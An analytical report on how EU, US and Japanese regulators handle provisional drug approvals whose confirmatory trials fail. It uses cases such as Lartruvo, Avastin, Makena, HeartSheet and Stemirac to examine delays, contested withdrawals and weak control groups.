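Olaratumab (Lartruvo) lost its authorisation quickly because a good trial produced a clear result. The Commission authorised it in November 2016 for advanced soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. The evidence was a single small trial in which patients who took Lartruvo with the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin lived longer than those who took doxorubicin alone. Its maker, Eli Lilly, had until January 2020 to report a larger trial.

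The company reported the first results to EMA in January 2019, a year early. The trial had randomly assigned 509 patients to receive doxorubicin with either Lartruvo or a placebo. Patients on Lartruvo did not live longer, and the drug did not improve the main secondary measures, including how long patients went before their cancer grew. In April 2019, EMA's committee recommended revoking its authorisation.

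Regulators acted before the next renewal, using the ordinary procedure in Article 20 of Regulation 726/2004, which lets the Commission ask EMA to review any authorised medicine at any time. The expiry date therefore played little part in the scheme's fastest removal for lack of efficacy. It probably helped that patients could still receive doxorubicin, so they lost only the part of the treatment that had failed.

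Lilly announced an access programme for patients as it prepared to withdraw the drug worldwide. Maksimova and colleagues think regulators should consider such arrangements more systematically, perhaps phasing the drug out gradually for people who seem to benefit. They also warn that patients and doctors can overestimate these benefits. The warning applies strongly to cancer drugs, because the drug will seem to have worked in someone whose disease happens to progress slowly.

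The Commission authorised belantamab mafodotin (Blenrep) in August 2020 for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, whose disease had progressed after at least four earlier therapies. The supporting trial compared two doses of Blenrep, with no other treatment as a control, and about a third of patients responded. After later data failed to confirm the original assessment, EMA's committee recommended against renewing the authorisation. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues date the outcome to 14 December 2023, more than six months before the last obligation was due.

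EMA's *Key figures in 2025* lists Blenrep among the cancer medicines that went through an initial evaluation that year, so the decision did not permanently exclude the drug. Its owner, like those of Iressa and Mylotarg in the United States, was willing to keep developing it after the first approval ended.

Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues found that only one other of their 26 medicines lost its authorisation. The maker of pralsetinib, a lung cancer drug, asked to withdraw the drug's authorisation in October 2024, more than two years before its final data were due.

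### Translarna: ten years without an answer

Ataluren (Translarna), like eteplirsen, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. EMA advised the maker to show a meaningful effect on both disability and muscle strength, but the main trial relied on a single measure, the distance patients could walk in six minutes. The drug still received a conditional authorisation in 2014.

The maker then ran the study that EMA had imposed. At the renewal in November 2016, the committee concluded that the results had not confirmed that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. It recommended another study instead of an end to the authorisation. Regulators could not easily accuse the maker of neglect, but the evidence was too inconclusive for them to convert the authorisation to a standard one.

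The conditional authorisation continued, and in June 2024 regulators were still debating whether to renew it. By then seven and a half years had passed since the committee found the first study inadequate, whereas the committee took three months to recommend revoking Lartruvo. The new study accounts for part of that delay, and trials in rare diseases are slow because few patients can be recruited. Maksimova and colleagues point out that strict deadlines could deprive such patients of an effective treatment, or lead researchers to use quicker, less reliable measurements. They also ask whether regulators did enough to protect patients during ten years of uncertainty.

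A second trial was defensible in 2016, because the first had left real doubt and families had few alternatives. But the committee could have set a date after which it would not renew the authorisation without convincing results. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval* stresses that Japan's scheme for cell and gene therapies has such a limit.

### Ocaliva: a revocation delayed in court

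EMA's committee recommended a conditional authorisation for the liver drug obeticholic acid (Ocaliva) in 2016. The Commission later revoked the authorisation. The General Court, which hears challenges to decisions by EU institutions, temporarily suspended the revocation, but it eventually took effect.

An expiring authorisation loses its usual advantage if a judge suspends the decision to end it. The medicine then stays on sale during the court case, much as a US drug does during a contested withdrawal.

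### Reform

The EU has been revising its pharmaceutical law since 2023. In its proposal, the European Commission (2023) aimed mainly to give patients across the EU timely and equitable access to medicines, and to prevent shortages. Maksimova and colleagues report concerns among Swedish government bodies that wider use of expedited schemes would lower standards of evidence. They also describe a proposal to define unmet need by whether a medicine meaningfully or substantially reduces illness and death. This definition could make the scheme more selective, though they note that people will disagree about what counts as substantial.

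Most of the new regulation will not apply until December 2028, so drug makers and regulators still work largely under the existing rules.

Manellari and colleagues propose keeping renewals annual for the first two years and extending the term to two years from the third, with closer monitoring of the trials. This would save work, and a yearly application adds little when the results are not due for three years. It would be riskier for a medicine whose trial is already late, because the maker would have to justify renewal only half as often.

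One proposal for medicines that have remained conditional for more than eight years is to use data from routine care or move the medicine to the scheme for exceptional circumstances. The move makes sense where a disease is so rare that nobody could complete the trial. Otherwise it would reward the maker for failing to supply the full evidence it had promised, since the maker could keep the product on sale and would no longer have to provide that evidence.

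## 2008–2023: Avastin and Makena, two withdrawals fought by their makers

A US drug maker that contests the withdrawal of an accelerated approval can keep selling the drug for that use until FDA makes a final decision. Genentech kept Avastin's breast cancer indication for 11 months this way. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for 30 months while its makers contested the withdrawal. In each case, FDA had based the approval on one promising trial whose results later trials did not confirm, and the maker eventually lost. A third contest, over the cancer drug Pepaxto, ended under the 2022 reform law.

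### Avastin: approved because it delayed tumour growth

Bevacizumab (Avastin) is an antibody that restricts a tumour's blood supply. The FDA first approved it in 2004, for colorectal cancer. Genentech later sought approval for metastatic breast cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body and is essentially incurable.

The company relied on a trial called E2100, which randomly assigned 722 patients to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, either alone or with Avastin. Median progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, was 11.3 months with both drugs and 5.8 months with paclitaxel alone. Overall survival did not differ significantly between the groups.

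FDA's outside advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007. They questioned whether slower tumour growth was a benefit if patients neither lived longer nor had fewer symptoms, according to *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, a memo by the head of FDA's cancer drug office (Pazdur, 2010). FDA nevertheless granted accelerated approval on 22 February 2008 because the drug delayed tumour growth by so much.

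There were reasons to doubt the size of the delay. Patients and doctors knew who was receiving Avastin, which could have influenced their judgement of whether a tumour had grown. A blinded review of the scans confirmed the delay, but data were incomplete for 10% of patients and another 34% were lost to follow-up (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015, *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*). The investigators had also stopped E2100 early, after 65% of the planned number of progressions and deaths. Researchers who stop a trial early because the difference looks impressive are more likely to do so when chance has exaggerated it. Pazdur thought this might have happened in E2100.

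### The confirmatory trials

Two trials that could confirm the benefit, AVADO and RIBBON1, were already under way when FDA approved the indication. Both used a placebo and kept patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving Avastin. They also paired Avastin with other chemotherapy drugs, which later became central to the dispute. This table gives FDA's figures for the delay:

| Trial | Chemotherapy | Patients | Added median time before the cancer grew or the patient died |
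|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 722 | 5.5 months |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 736 | 0.9 months |
| RIBBON1, first group | A taxane or an anthracycline | 622 | 1.2 months |
| RIBBON1, second group | Capecitabine | 615 | 2.9 months |

In the later trials, Avastin delayed tumour progression by a small but statistically significant amount. But FDA had made continued approval depend on either a delay similar to the one in E2100 or longer survival, and the trials showed neither. Severe, life-threatening or fatal adverse events were also more common with Avastin, affecting 37% of patients who received it across the three trials, compared with 23% of those on chemotherapy alone. Pazdur attributed the deaths of 0.8% to 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials to the drug.

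Genentech submitted the results on 16 November 2009, according to FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of Breast Cancer Indication for AVASTIN (Bevacizumab)* (2012). In July 2010 the advisers voted 12 to 1 for withdrawal. FDA formally proposed it on 16 December 2010, when about 17,000 women were taking Avastin for breast cancer.

### The 2011 hearing

Genentech requested a hearing a week later, and FDA held it on 28 and 29 June 2011. The company argued that Avastin might work especially well with paclitaxel. If so, the E2100 result could be correct even though trials with other chemotherapy drugs were disappointing.

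Pazdur had already rejected this argument in his memo. He found no laboratory or clinical evidence of a special interaction with paclitaxel, and pointed out that Genentech had proposed AVADO and RIBBON1 as confirmatory trials, expecting a similar effect whichever chemotherapy was used. Genentech's theory was possible, but it would have been more convincing if the company had raised it before seeing the results.

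Most of the roughly 450 public submissions asked FDA to keep the indication, and some patients at the hearing called themselves "super-responders" who owed their lives to Avastin. FDA accepted that some patients might benefit, but nobody knew how to identify them in advance. Patients also took Avastin with chemotherapy, so a good outcome in one patient did not show which drug was responsible.

The testimony was also unbalanced, because women who had died could not attend. A speaker from SHARE, a group of cancer survivors, described one member who had bled severely and another who had a brain haemorrhage, and said such people "don't come to testify".

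Genentech's last offer was to accept a narrower indication while it ran another trial, according to Pink Sheet's *Genentech Restricts Population In Last-Ditch Bid To Keep Avastin's Breast Cancer Claim*. FDA had accepted something similar for the lung cancer drug Iressa, which it restricted mainly to existing patients. But the advisers voted unanimously against keeping Avastin's indication during a new trial. On 18 November 2011, Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the indication in a 69-page decision. She said Genentech had not identified any group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim*. The company did not appeal.

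The Avastin case was the first in which FDA completed the hearing procedure for withdrawing an accelerated approval, according to Karst (2011), in *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*. The 1992 rule allowed the staff who proposed the withdrawal to advise Hamburg privately. She instead communicated with them about the case only on the record, as she did with Genentech, to protect the independence of her decision.

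That was fair to Genentech, but FDA staff found the contest exhausting. One of the senior FDA officials interviewed for *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) remembered it as "Armageddon" and complained that companies accept a provisional approval and then treat it as "a vested right". If officials expect every contested withdrawal to be this exhausting, they have a reason to avoid proposing one.

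### Europe and the US insurers

European regulators reviewed the same three trials and kept part of the indication. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for AVASTIN* (2011) recommended that patients continue to receive Avastin with paclitaxel, but not with docetaxel. The agency also refused to add the combination with capecitabine.

EMA disagreed with FDA on two points. It regarded a delay in tumour growth as a benefit in itself, provided that survival was no worse. It also assessed each chemotherapy drug separately, so the disappointing results with docetaxel did not count heavily against paclitaxel. This was close to Genentech's argument. For docetaxel, EMA put the gain in AVADO at 1.9 months, about double FDA's figure. It still judged this too little, because patients who received the same combination in RIBBON1 gained only 0.8 months and may have died sooner.

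The European decision shows that Genentech's position was scientifically respectable, but FDA could still have been right, because no second trial had reproduced the 5.5-month delay with ordinary paclitaxel. Patients in England had little prospect of public funding for the treatment anyway, because NICE, which advises the health service on what to fund, declined to recommend Avastin with either paclitaxel or docetaxel in *Bevacizumab in combination with a taxane for the first-line treatment* (2010).

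In the United States, Avastin stayed on sale for colon, lung, kidney and brain cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer "off-label" (for a use FDA has not approved) if someone would pay. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, said it would keep paying. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many insurers follow, voted 24 to 0 to keep recommending Avastin with paclitaxel. Vitry and colleagues note that nine of the 27 members of its breast cancer panel had received financial support from Genentech. Blue Shield of California became the first large insurer to stop paying, about three months after the hearing.

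Doctors were already using Avastin less for breast cancer before FDA proposed withdrawal. Vitry and colleagues cite a study of 122 US cancer practices in which this use fell by 37% between May and November 2010. By the eve of the final decision it had fallen by 63%. Neither guidelines nor insurers' policies changed in a way that would explain the decline, so the trial results and the advisers' vote probably caused much of it.

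### Makena: one trial, then a much larger one

Hydroxyprogesterone caproate (Makena) is a synthetic hormone. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011 for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth prematurely without induced labour.

The approval relied on a US trial published in 2003. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women* reports that 36.3% of women on the drug in that trial gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early because the benefit looked clear, as had happened with E2100. The 2003 trial was too small to establish whether the babies were healthier, so FDA required a second trial, PROLONG, to find out.

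PROLONG enrolled 1,708 women, almost four times as many as the first trial. It measured births before 35 weeks and a combined index of illness and death among newborns. Makena made no significant difference to either. It also did not reduce births before 32 or 37 weeks (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*). PROLONG therefore cast doubt on both the effect on which Makena's approval was based and the hoped-for benefit to babies.

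In October 2019, FDA's advisers narrowly recommended withdrawing Makena. Pink Sheet reported that the chief executive of AMAG Pharmaceuticals, which then owned the drug, indicated that the company would seek a hearing if FDA tried to withdraw it. FDA proposed withdrawal on 5 October 2020, and AMAG asked for a hearing nine days later. Covis Pharma then bought AMAG and continued to fight the withdrawal.

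### The arguments over Makena

At the hearing in October 2022, Covis agreed that PROLONG had not verified a benefit to babies, but argued that the trial had studied the wrong women. Most lived outside the United States, many of them in Ukraine and Russia, and they had a lower risk of premature birth than the women in the first trial. The two groups also differed in race, education, marital status and substance use. Covis said that with fewer premature births to prevent, PROLONG was too small to detect the drug's effect.

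FDA's drug centre responded by testing whether these differences changed Makena's effect, since a drug can work in one population and fail in another. If the differences explained the result, Makena should have worked better in the higher-risk women within each trial, but the centre found no such pattern. In the first trial, for example, Makena's effect was much the same in Black women as in other women. PROLONG showed no benefit in any of the subgroups specified in advance. One adviser noted that if PROLONG had merely been too small, its results should still have leaned towards a benefit, and they did not.

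Covis also identified 87 women in PROLONG, about 5% of the total, who were at particularly high risk and seemed to benefit. It proposed restricting Makena to similar women while it ran a new trial. But Covis had chosen this group after seeing the data, and had used a new measure, the time from joining the trial to delivery. FDA staff objected that this measure counted stillbirths and miscarriages the same way as live births. Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating", so although it was a good reason to run another trial, it was weak support for selling the drug in the meantime.

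Several speakers worried about losing the only approved treatment. The Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance, a patient advocacy group, argued that FDA should not use a trial mostly of white women in Europe to decide what was available to women of colour in the United States, who bear much of the burden of premature birth. The adviser Dr Ellenberg answered that unmet need was not enough: "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." Makena also has known risks, including blood clots and allergic reactions. One study had suggested a possible cancer risk in children exposed before birth, which FDA treated as uncertain.

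Covis claimed that a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on the market. Most advisers thought it would be harder. The committee's patient representative said that if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it instead of joining a trial. But one adviser feared that withdrawal would put women off joining.

Covis also cited midodrine and Iressa, which FDA had left on the market after their confirmatory trials fell short. FDA argued that those cases were different.

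Much of the disagreement was about who had the burden of proof. Some advisers stressed that the two trials conflicted and that nobody had shown Makena to be useless. One abstained for this reason when the committee voted 13 to 1 that the evidence did not show that the drug worked. FDA held that the maker has to show that a drug works, so unresolved doubt counts against the maker. This seems right for a provisional approval, since otherwise a maker could keep one indefinitely by producing inconclusive trials.

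The committee voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during another trial. Celia Witten, the FDA official who presided, agreed. On 6 April 2023 the Commissioner and the agency's chief scientist withdrew Makena and eight generic versions, effective that day (FDA, 2023). Fortune (2023) described it as the first time FDA had formally forced a drug with this kind of early approval off the market; Avastin had lost only one indication. A pooled analysis of randomised trials, *17-Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone vs. Placebo for Preventing of Recurrent Preterm Birth*, had found no reduction in premature births before FDA made its decision.

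### Where the time went

| Delay | Avastin | Makena |
|---|---|---|
| From approval to trial results | 21 months | Less than 9 years |
| From results to proposed withdrawal | 13 months | At least 11 months |
| From proposal to withdrawal | 11 months | 30 months |
| Total | 3 years 9 months | 12 years 2 months |

The first two Makena figures are limits, based on the advisers' meeting of October 2019, by which time the results were in.

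For Makena, the wait for the trial was by far the longest delay, and a quicker hearing could not have shortened it. Avastin's results came much sooner, partly because both trials were already running at approval. FDA then took longer to propose the Avastin withdrawal than to complete the contested procedure.

Makena's contest lasted almost three times as long as Avastin's, although the hearing took only three days. FDA took ten months to grant Covis's request for a hearing and another 14 to hold it. During those 14 months, the two sides argued over access to documents and other procedural matters, while Witten decided what to ask the committee and consulted both sides on the expertise it needed. The final decision came almost six months after the hearing.

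Personnel changes may have added to the delay. The acting Commissioner, Janet Woodcock, stepped aside because she had worked on the case earlier, and she appointed another official to decide it, who later left for another post. Covis was entitled to contest the withdrawal, but it did not cause all of the delay, since FDA had no deadlines of its own to meet.

### What a maker gains by contesting

A company can continue approved sales while it contests a withdrawal, and it does not have to return the money if it loses. Vitry and colleagues report that financial analysts estimated that losing the breast cancer indication could cost Genentech nearly $1 billion in sales. They do not give the period, but if the estimate is for one year, it equals about $83 million a month, or roughly $900 million over the 11-month contest.

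That figure is too high because doctors were already prescribing less Avastin. If use fell steadily from 63% to 37% of its May 2010 level during the contest, sales would have been nearer $460 million. Genentech's gain from the delay was smaller still, because it had to pay to make and sell the drug and would have kept some off-label sales after an immediate withdrawal. Even so, a hearing would have to be extraordinarily expensive to outweigh that gain.

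The same reasoning applies to Makena, even without a dollar figure. Witten reports that use had fallen by 45% since PROLONG was published. If use stayed at that level, the 30 months during which the maker fought withdrawal brought in about as much revenue as 16 months of sales at the old rate, assuming prices and the brand's market share held steady.

A company that contests a withdrawal may also succeed. Shire kept midodrine on the market by agreeing to more trials, and Genentech and Covis both offered to run more trials of their drugs. A company therefore has a financial reason to fight even if it expects to lose, although Genentech and Covis may also have believed their drugs worked.

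Most makers nevertheless withdraw voluntarily. A large company needs FDA's cooperation on its other drugs, and a public fight over a failed trial can damage its reputation with doctors. These pressures are probably weaker for a company that depends heavily on one product.

FDA can reduce the incentive by deciding faster. If it had decided the Makena case in 11 months, as it did with Avastin, sales would have ended 19 months sooner.

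## 2014–2026: Japan's approvals that expire unless efficacy is shown

Japan's conditional and time-limited approval for cell and gene therapies has an end date, like Australia's provisional registration, and a maker that wants to keep selling its product must win a new approval. Japanese regulators therefore do not have to fight the maker of a failed therapy the way FDA fought Genentech and Covis. Three makers have applied for a new approval so far. Two of their products lost their approval, and a government panel has endorsed the third for full approval. All three conditional approvals stayed in force for months after their terms ended.

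### Which products qualify

Japan created the scheme in a 2013 revision of its drug and device law. Article 23-26 covers "regenerative medical products", a category that includes treatments made from processed human cells and gene therapies. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) grants the approvals, and the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviews the evidence. According to MHLW's *Guidance for Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2024), a product qualifies if:

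1. it is heterogeneous, meaning that its composition or its activity in the body varies;
2. regulators predict that it will have the effect the maker proposes;
3. regulators do not expect its harms to be so serious that it has no value.

Cell therapies usually meet the first condition because cells taken from people are not uniform, and growing them in a laboratory changes them further. MHLW argues that this variation slows the confirmation of efficacy because makers need to test many patients, and the diseases are often rare. Patients with life-threatening diseases could die waiting. But the variation is also a reason to distrust small trials, because later patients may receive a somewhat different product from the one that helped trial participants.

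"Predicted" efficacy is a lower standard than demonstrated efficacy. The guidance recommends that makers choose a clinically meaningful outcome and set a criterion for success in advance. It bases trial sizes on a two-sided significance level of 10% instead of the usual 5%, which doubles the chance that an ineffective product will appear to work. Makers can also argue for predicted efficacy after seeing the results, for example if some patients with a progressive and irreversible disease responded meaningfully. Regulators judged the first four products case by case, before this guidance existed.

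The maker's application must include a plan for confirming efficacy. The ministry consults an advisory council before granting an approval and sets a term of up to seven years. In principle, every patient who receives the product then enters a follow-up study. This gives regulators data on all users, which FDA and EMA seldom have. But because the study includes only treated patients, the maker has to find comparison patients elsewhere.

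### Two ways past the end date

The maker must apply again before the approval's term ends. MHLW's *Handling of the Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2025) explains that the ministry can extend the term by up to three years, after consulting the council, if a proper review particularly requires it. A seven-year approval could therefore last ten years.

Under Article 23-26, an approval also stays in force past its end date if the maker has applied on time and the ministry has not yet decided. A refusal after that date ends the approval immediately, but an earlier refusal leaves it in force until the end date unless the ministry separately revokes it.

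| Product | Provisional approval | End of term | New application | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet | September 2015 | September 2023, after a three-year extension | 7 September 2023 | Ministry's council backed refusal, July 2024 |
| Collategene | March 2019 | 25 March 2024 | 31 May 2023 | Maker withdrew its application, June 2024 |
| Stemirac | December 2018 | 27 December 2025 | 14 November 2025 | Panel endorsed full approval, October 2026 |

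HeartSheet's approval outlasted its extended term by about ten months, Collategene's by three and Stemirac's by more than nine. Letting approvals run over seems reasonable, since it ensures that patients don't lose an effective treatment because officials are slow. But it also rewards makers for applying late. The makers of HeartSheet and Stemirac applied less than two months before their terms ended, whereas a European maker should apply six months ahead.

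### HeartSheet: approved on seven patients

HeartSheet is a treatment for severe heart failure caused by poor blood supply to the heart muscle. Surgeons remove some muscle, usually from the patient's thigh, and the manufacturer, Terumo, grows cells from it. Hospital staff form the cells into thin sheets. A surgeon then opens the patient's chest and lays five sheets on the surface of the heart.

The ministry approved HeartSheet for five years based on a seven-patient trial with no comparison group, according to MHLW's *条件期限付き再生医療等製品の診療報酬上の算定方法の見直しについて* (2025), a paper on what public insurance should pay for such products. Terumo then had to compare everyone who received HeartSheet with similar patients who did not. It began following treated patients in May 2016, but contracts with hospitals took longer than expected and enrolment lagged. In January 2019, 20 months before the approval was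 to expire, the ministry extended the term to eight years.

MHLW's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) states that the main outcome of Terumo's study was death from heart disease and related causes. Terumo had assumed a very large effect, with 95% of treated patients avoiding such a death for two years, compared with 75% of untreated patients. It ended up comparing 49 treated patients with 102 controls. Another 11 patients had muscle removed but never received the sheets, in nine cases because the cells grown from the muscle did not meet the product's specifications.

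Patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and the groups differed. The controls were on average 71 years old and the treated patients 61. Terumo adjusted for the differences with propensity scores. It estimated each patient's probability of being in the treated group from characteristics such as age, heart function and blood test results, then weighted the patients so that the two groups resembled each other on those characteristics.

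The adjustment reversed the comparison, changing all-cause mortality from 20% to 26% among treated patients and from 28% to 22% among controls. HeartSheet had probably appeared better before the adjustment because its patients were younger. The adjusted figures are better evidence, but they could still be biased if the groups differed in ways that Terumo did not measure.

### What a hazard ratio of 1.9 means

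The adjusted hazard ratio for heart-related deaths was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 4.4), meaning that treated patients died of these causes at an estimated rate almost twice that of the controls.

The interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, from a death rate 20% lower with HeartSheet to one more than four times as high. Because the range includes 1, which means no difference, the study did not show that HeartSheet raised the death rate, nor did it rule out a modest benefit.

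The interval excluded the benefit that Terumo had hoped for. If 95% of treated patients and 75% of controls had avoided heart-related death for two years, the hazard ratio would have been about 0.2, far below the interval's lower bound. The interval accounts for chance but not bias, although an unmeasured difference between the groups would have had to be very large to hide an effect of that size.

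### Terumo's case and the refusal

Terumo conceded that HeartSheet had failed on the main outcome, but argued that the other results, taken together, showed efficacy. Its most striking evidence was doctors' ratings of symptoms. The share of treated patients in the two most severe classes of heart failure fell from 98% to 26% within a year, while among controls it fell from 93% to 65%.

PMDA objected that the doctors knew who had received HeartSheet, which could have influenced their ratings. An independent laboratory that measured how well patients' hearts pumped found no greater improvement in the treated group. Some patients may have felt better after a major operation that they and their doctors hoped would work, but that does not show the cells had any effect.

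Terumo also pointed to patients with relatively good predicted survival, among whom the hazard ratio for death was 0.5. But the interval ran from 0.1 to 1.8, and Terumo could not calculate predicted survival for 29% of the treated patients and 44% of the controls. Some measures of hospital admissions favoured HeartSheet, while other, closely related ones did not. A maker that can choose among this many results after seeing them will usually find a few that look encouraging.

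The agency found no new safety problems, but it considered the risks of chest surgery under general anaesthesia unacceptable for a product that had not been shown to work. On 24 July 2024 the ministry's advisory council agreed that HeartSheet should not receive full approval, and Terumo gave up the provisional approval the next day. The ministry's committee concluded that the 2015 decision to presume efficacy had been "not inappropriate".

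Japanese law required Terumo to show efficacy, so an inconclusive study was enough to refuse its application. When a study of Translarna was inconclusive, European regulators ordered another one, and the drug stayed on the market. Japan reached its decision less than 11 months after Terumo applied, whereas the FDA took 30 months to withdraw Makena after proposing to do so.

The expiry date did much less to speed up the evidence. Almost nine years passed between HeartSheet's approval and its refusal, most of them spent collecting data. Few patients received the treatment, which limited the harm it could do but also slowed the study.

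### Collategene: an approval that lapsed when the maker withdrew

Collategene is an injection of DNA that carries the gene for a growth factor. AnGes, a Japanese biotechnology company, developed it to heal leg ulcers in people with blocked arteries. The early evidence for Collategene was better than that for HeartSheet because it included a double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who received the treatment. In March 2019, the ministry approved it for five years.

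In the follow-up study, AnGes compared patients given Collategene with untreated patients by the share of ulcers that had closed completely after 12 weeks. MHLW reports that the study did not reproduce the results of the double-blind trial. Everyone knew who had received Collategene, which usually biases results in favour of the treatment, so the failure is hard to dismiss. A difference between the groups could still have hidden some benefit, for instance if the untreated patients had milder ulcers.

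AnGes withdrew its application on 27 June 2024. The approval's term had ended in March, and only the pending application had kept it in force, so the approval lapsed the same day, as MHLW's notice of withdrawal (2024) records. MHLW's *「コラテジェン筋注用 4mg」の保険診療上の取扱いについて* (2024), a notice on insured treatment, announced a prompt recall of the stock already on the market and asked hospitals to stop using the product on insured patients. Doctors therefore could not keep using it, whereas off-label prescribing of Avastin continued after that drug lost its breast cancer indication.

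AnGes stopped selling Collategene in Japan to prepare a fresh submission, according to Pharma Japan's *AnGes Alters Strategy for Collategene, Halts Japan Sales for Fresh Submission*. In August 2024, Pharma Japan also reported that Mitsubishi had withdrawn from its deal with AnGes.

A maker might withdraw an application to keep bad results from becoming public. Under the ministry's 2025 notification on the scheme, PMDA will complete and publish its review even if the maker withdraws. The ministry considers publishing the results extremely important because patients accepted a treatment whose efficacy was not yet established.

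### Stemirac: the first to reach full approval, or nearly

Stemirac treats recent spinal cord injuries. The manufacturer, Nipro, grows stem cells from the patient's bone marrow, and doctors return them through a drip. In December 2018, the ministry approved it for seven years after a trial with no control group in 13 patients at one hospital.

Twelve of the 13 patients had improved by at least one grade on a standard severity scale by 220 days after injury. Some people with spinal injuries regain function without special treatment, and rehabilitation also helps. The trial had no comparison group, so there was no way to tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from the cells.

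Nipro's follow-up study had two parts, both using outside patients as controls:

- Among people with the most severe grade of injury, in the neck, it compared 27 treated patients with 54 controls and counted how many improved by at least two grades.
- Among people with the next two grades, it compared 63 treated patients with 125 controls and counted how many improved by at least one grade.

On 15 October 2026 a ministry panel endorsed full approval of Stemirac. The next day the health minister, Kenichiro Ueno, announced that it would be the first product to go from a conditional and time-limited approval to a full one, according to the Japanese news report *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承* (Akinai 春夏冬, 2026). The ministry still had to complete the formal approval.

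Ueno called Stemirac groundbreaking and mentioned patients who had become able to walk after receiving it alongside rehabilitation. Such cases are encouraging, but like the original trial, they don't show how patients would have fared without Stemirac. The comparison with untreated patients matters more, but as of 18 October neither Nipro nor the ministry had published its results. The panel also met in private to protect commercial information, so outsiders could not check whether its decision was well founded.

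### Products still within their terms

Five other products have provisional approvals that have not yet reached their end dates:

| Product | Use | Approved | Term ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevidys | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | 13 May 2025 | 12 May 2028 |
| Delytact | Malignant glioma, a brain cancer | 11 June 2021 | 10 June 2028 |
| Akuugo | Lasting paralysis after a brain injury | 31 July 2024 | 30 July 2031 |
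| ReHeart | Severe heart failure | 6 March 2026 | 5 March 2033 |
| Amchepry | Parkinson's disease | 6 March 2026 | 5 March 2033 |

Most of these dates come from *再生医療等製品の市販後調査* (Maruyama [丸山], 2026), slides by the head of PMDA's review office for these products. The slides date the last two approvals to 2025 and the end of their terms to 2032, which looks like a misprint. The ministry approved both in March 2026 (Pharma Japan, *Japan Health Minister Lauds Approval of iPSC-Based Therapies*, 2026), so their seven-year terms should end in 2033.

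ReHeart and Amchepry are the first treatments in practical use made from iPS cells, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. iPS cells are adult cells that scientists have reprogrammed so they can turn into other types, such as heart muscle or nerve cells.

ReHeart treats much the same patients as HeartSheet did, and its early evidence was similarly thin, coming from eight patients with no control group. Chuikyo (2026), the council that advises on what public insurance pays for, explains that regulators relied on the guidance's example of a progressive, irreversible disease in which some patients respond. In the follow-up study, the maker will track 75 patients for a year and count those whose exercise capacity has improved and whose main pumping chamber has not enlarged. These measures are more objective than doctors' ratings of symptoms, but they are surrogates, whereas HeartSheet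 had to show that it prevented deaths.

The term begins at approval, even if nobody can use the product yet. News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital* reports that the first patient received the approved Parkinson's treatment in early October 2026, so seven months of Amchepry's term had passed before its maker could start following patients. HeartSheet lost about eight months in the same way.

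Japan's time-limited approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy also sold in the United States, lasts only three years. This short term is feasible because the maker will mainly follow children treated in an earlier trial. Regulators could use short terms more often if they approved products whose confirmatory data were already being collected.

### Small trials and borrowed controls

The most obvious objection to the scheme is that it accepts tiny trials. HeartSheet, Stemirac and Delytact were approved after single-group trials of 7, 13 and 19 patients, respectively. Results from so few people can easily reflect chance, or the investigators' choice of patients likely to do well. Akuugo's maker, by contrast, compared 46 treated patients with 15 who had sham surgery, and neither the patients nor the assessors knew who had received which.

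The follow-up studies are larger, but many have weak comparison groups. Delytact's controls are patients diagnosed at the same hospitals at least two years before those hospitals began using Delytact. The maker will match the groups on ten factors, but if care for brain cancer improved in the meantime, Delytact will look better than it is. For Elevidys, the maker will compare about 100 treated boys with about 170 others, using records collected in the past. In Akuugo's follow-up, the 14 controls will receive only rehabilitation, with no sham operation, so the study will be more open to bias than the trial it is meant to confirm.

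This problem is hard to avoid once patients can get a product without risking a placebo. The ministry tells makers in its guidance to consider random assignment and blinding, and a maker could begin a randomised trial before approval, as Genentech did for Avastin. Japan could make such an early start a condition of the scheme. Some products would take longer to reach patients, but regulators would have much better evidence for their decision at the end of the term.

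Defenders of the scheme can fairly reply that HeartSheet's controls were good enough to keep a bad product from winning full approval. But the same methods might miss an ineffective product whose patients happened to do better. Stemirac will be a useful case once the data are public, because its follow-up relied on outside controls and led to a favourable decision.

### Who pays while the evidence comes in

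Under Japan's scheme, public health insurance covers the products while their makers are still collecting evidence, whereas in a clinical trial the sponsor normally pays for the experimental treatment. In 2019 one Stemirac treatment cost about ¥15 million, and Nipro predicted peak annual sales of ¥3.7 billion for the product.

Insurers and the pricing council lost patience with the scheme in 2024, when HeartSheet and Collategene were both removed from the list of insured products. According to the headlines in Pharma Japan's *Chuikyo Agrees to Vet Conditional Scheme for Regenerative Medicine*, the council agreed in May 2025 to examine the scheme and called for stricter pricing that October. In November it backed halving the profit coefficient, which determines how much profit the price allows for. The headlines also report that new pricing rules followed in January 2026, beginning with Elevidys.

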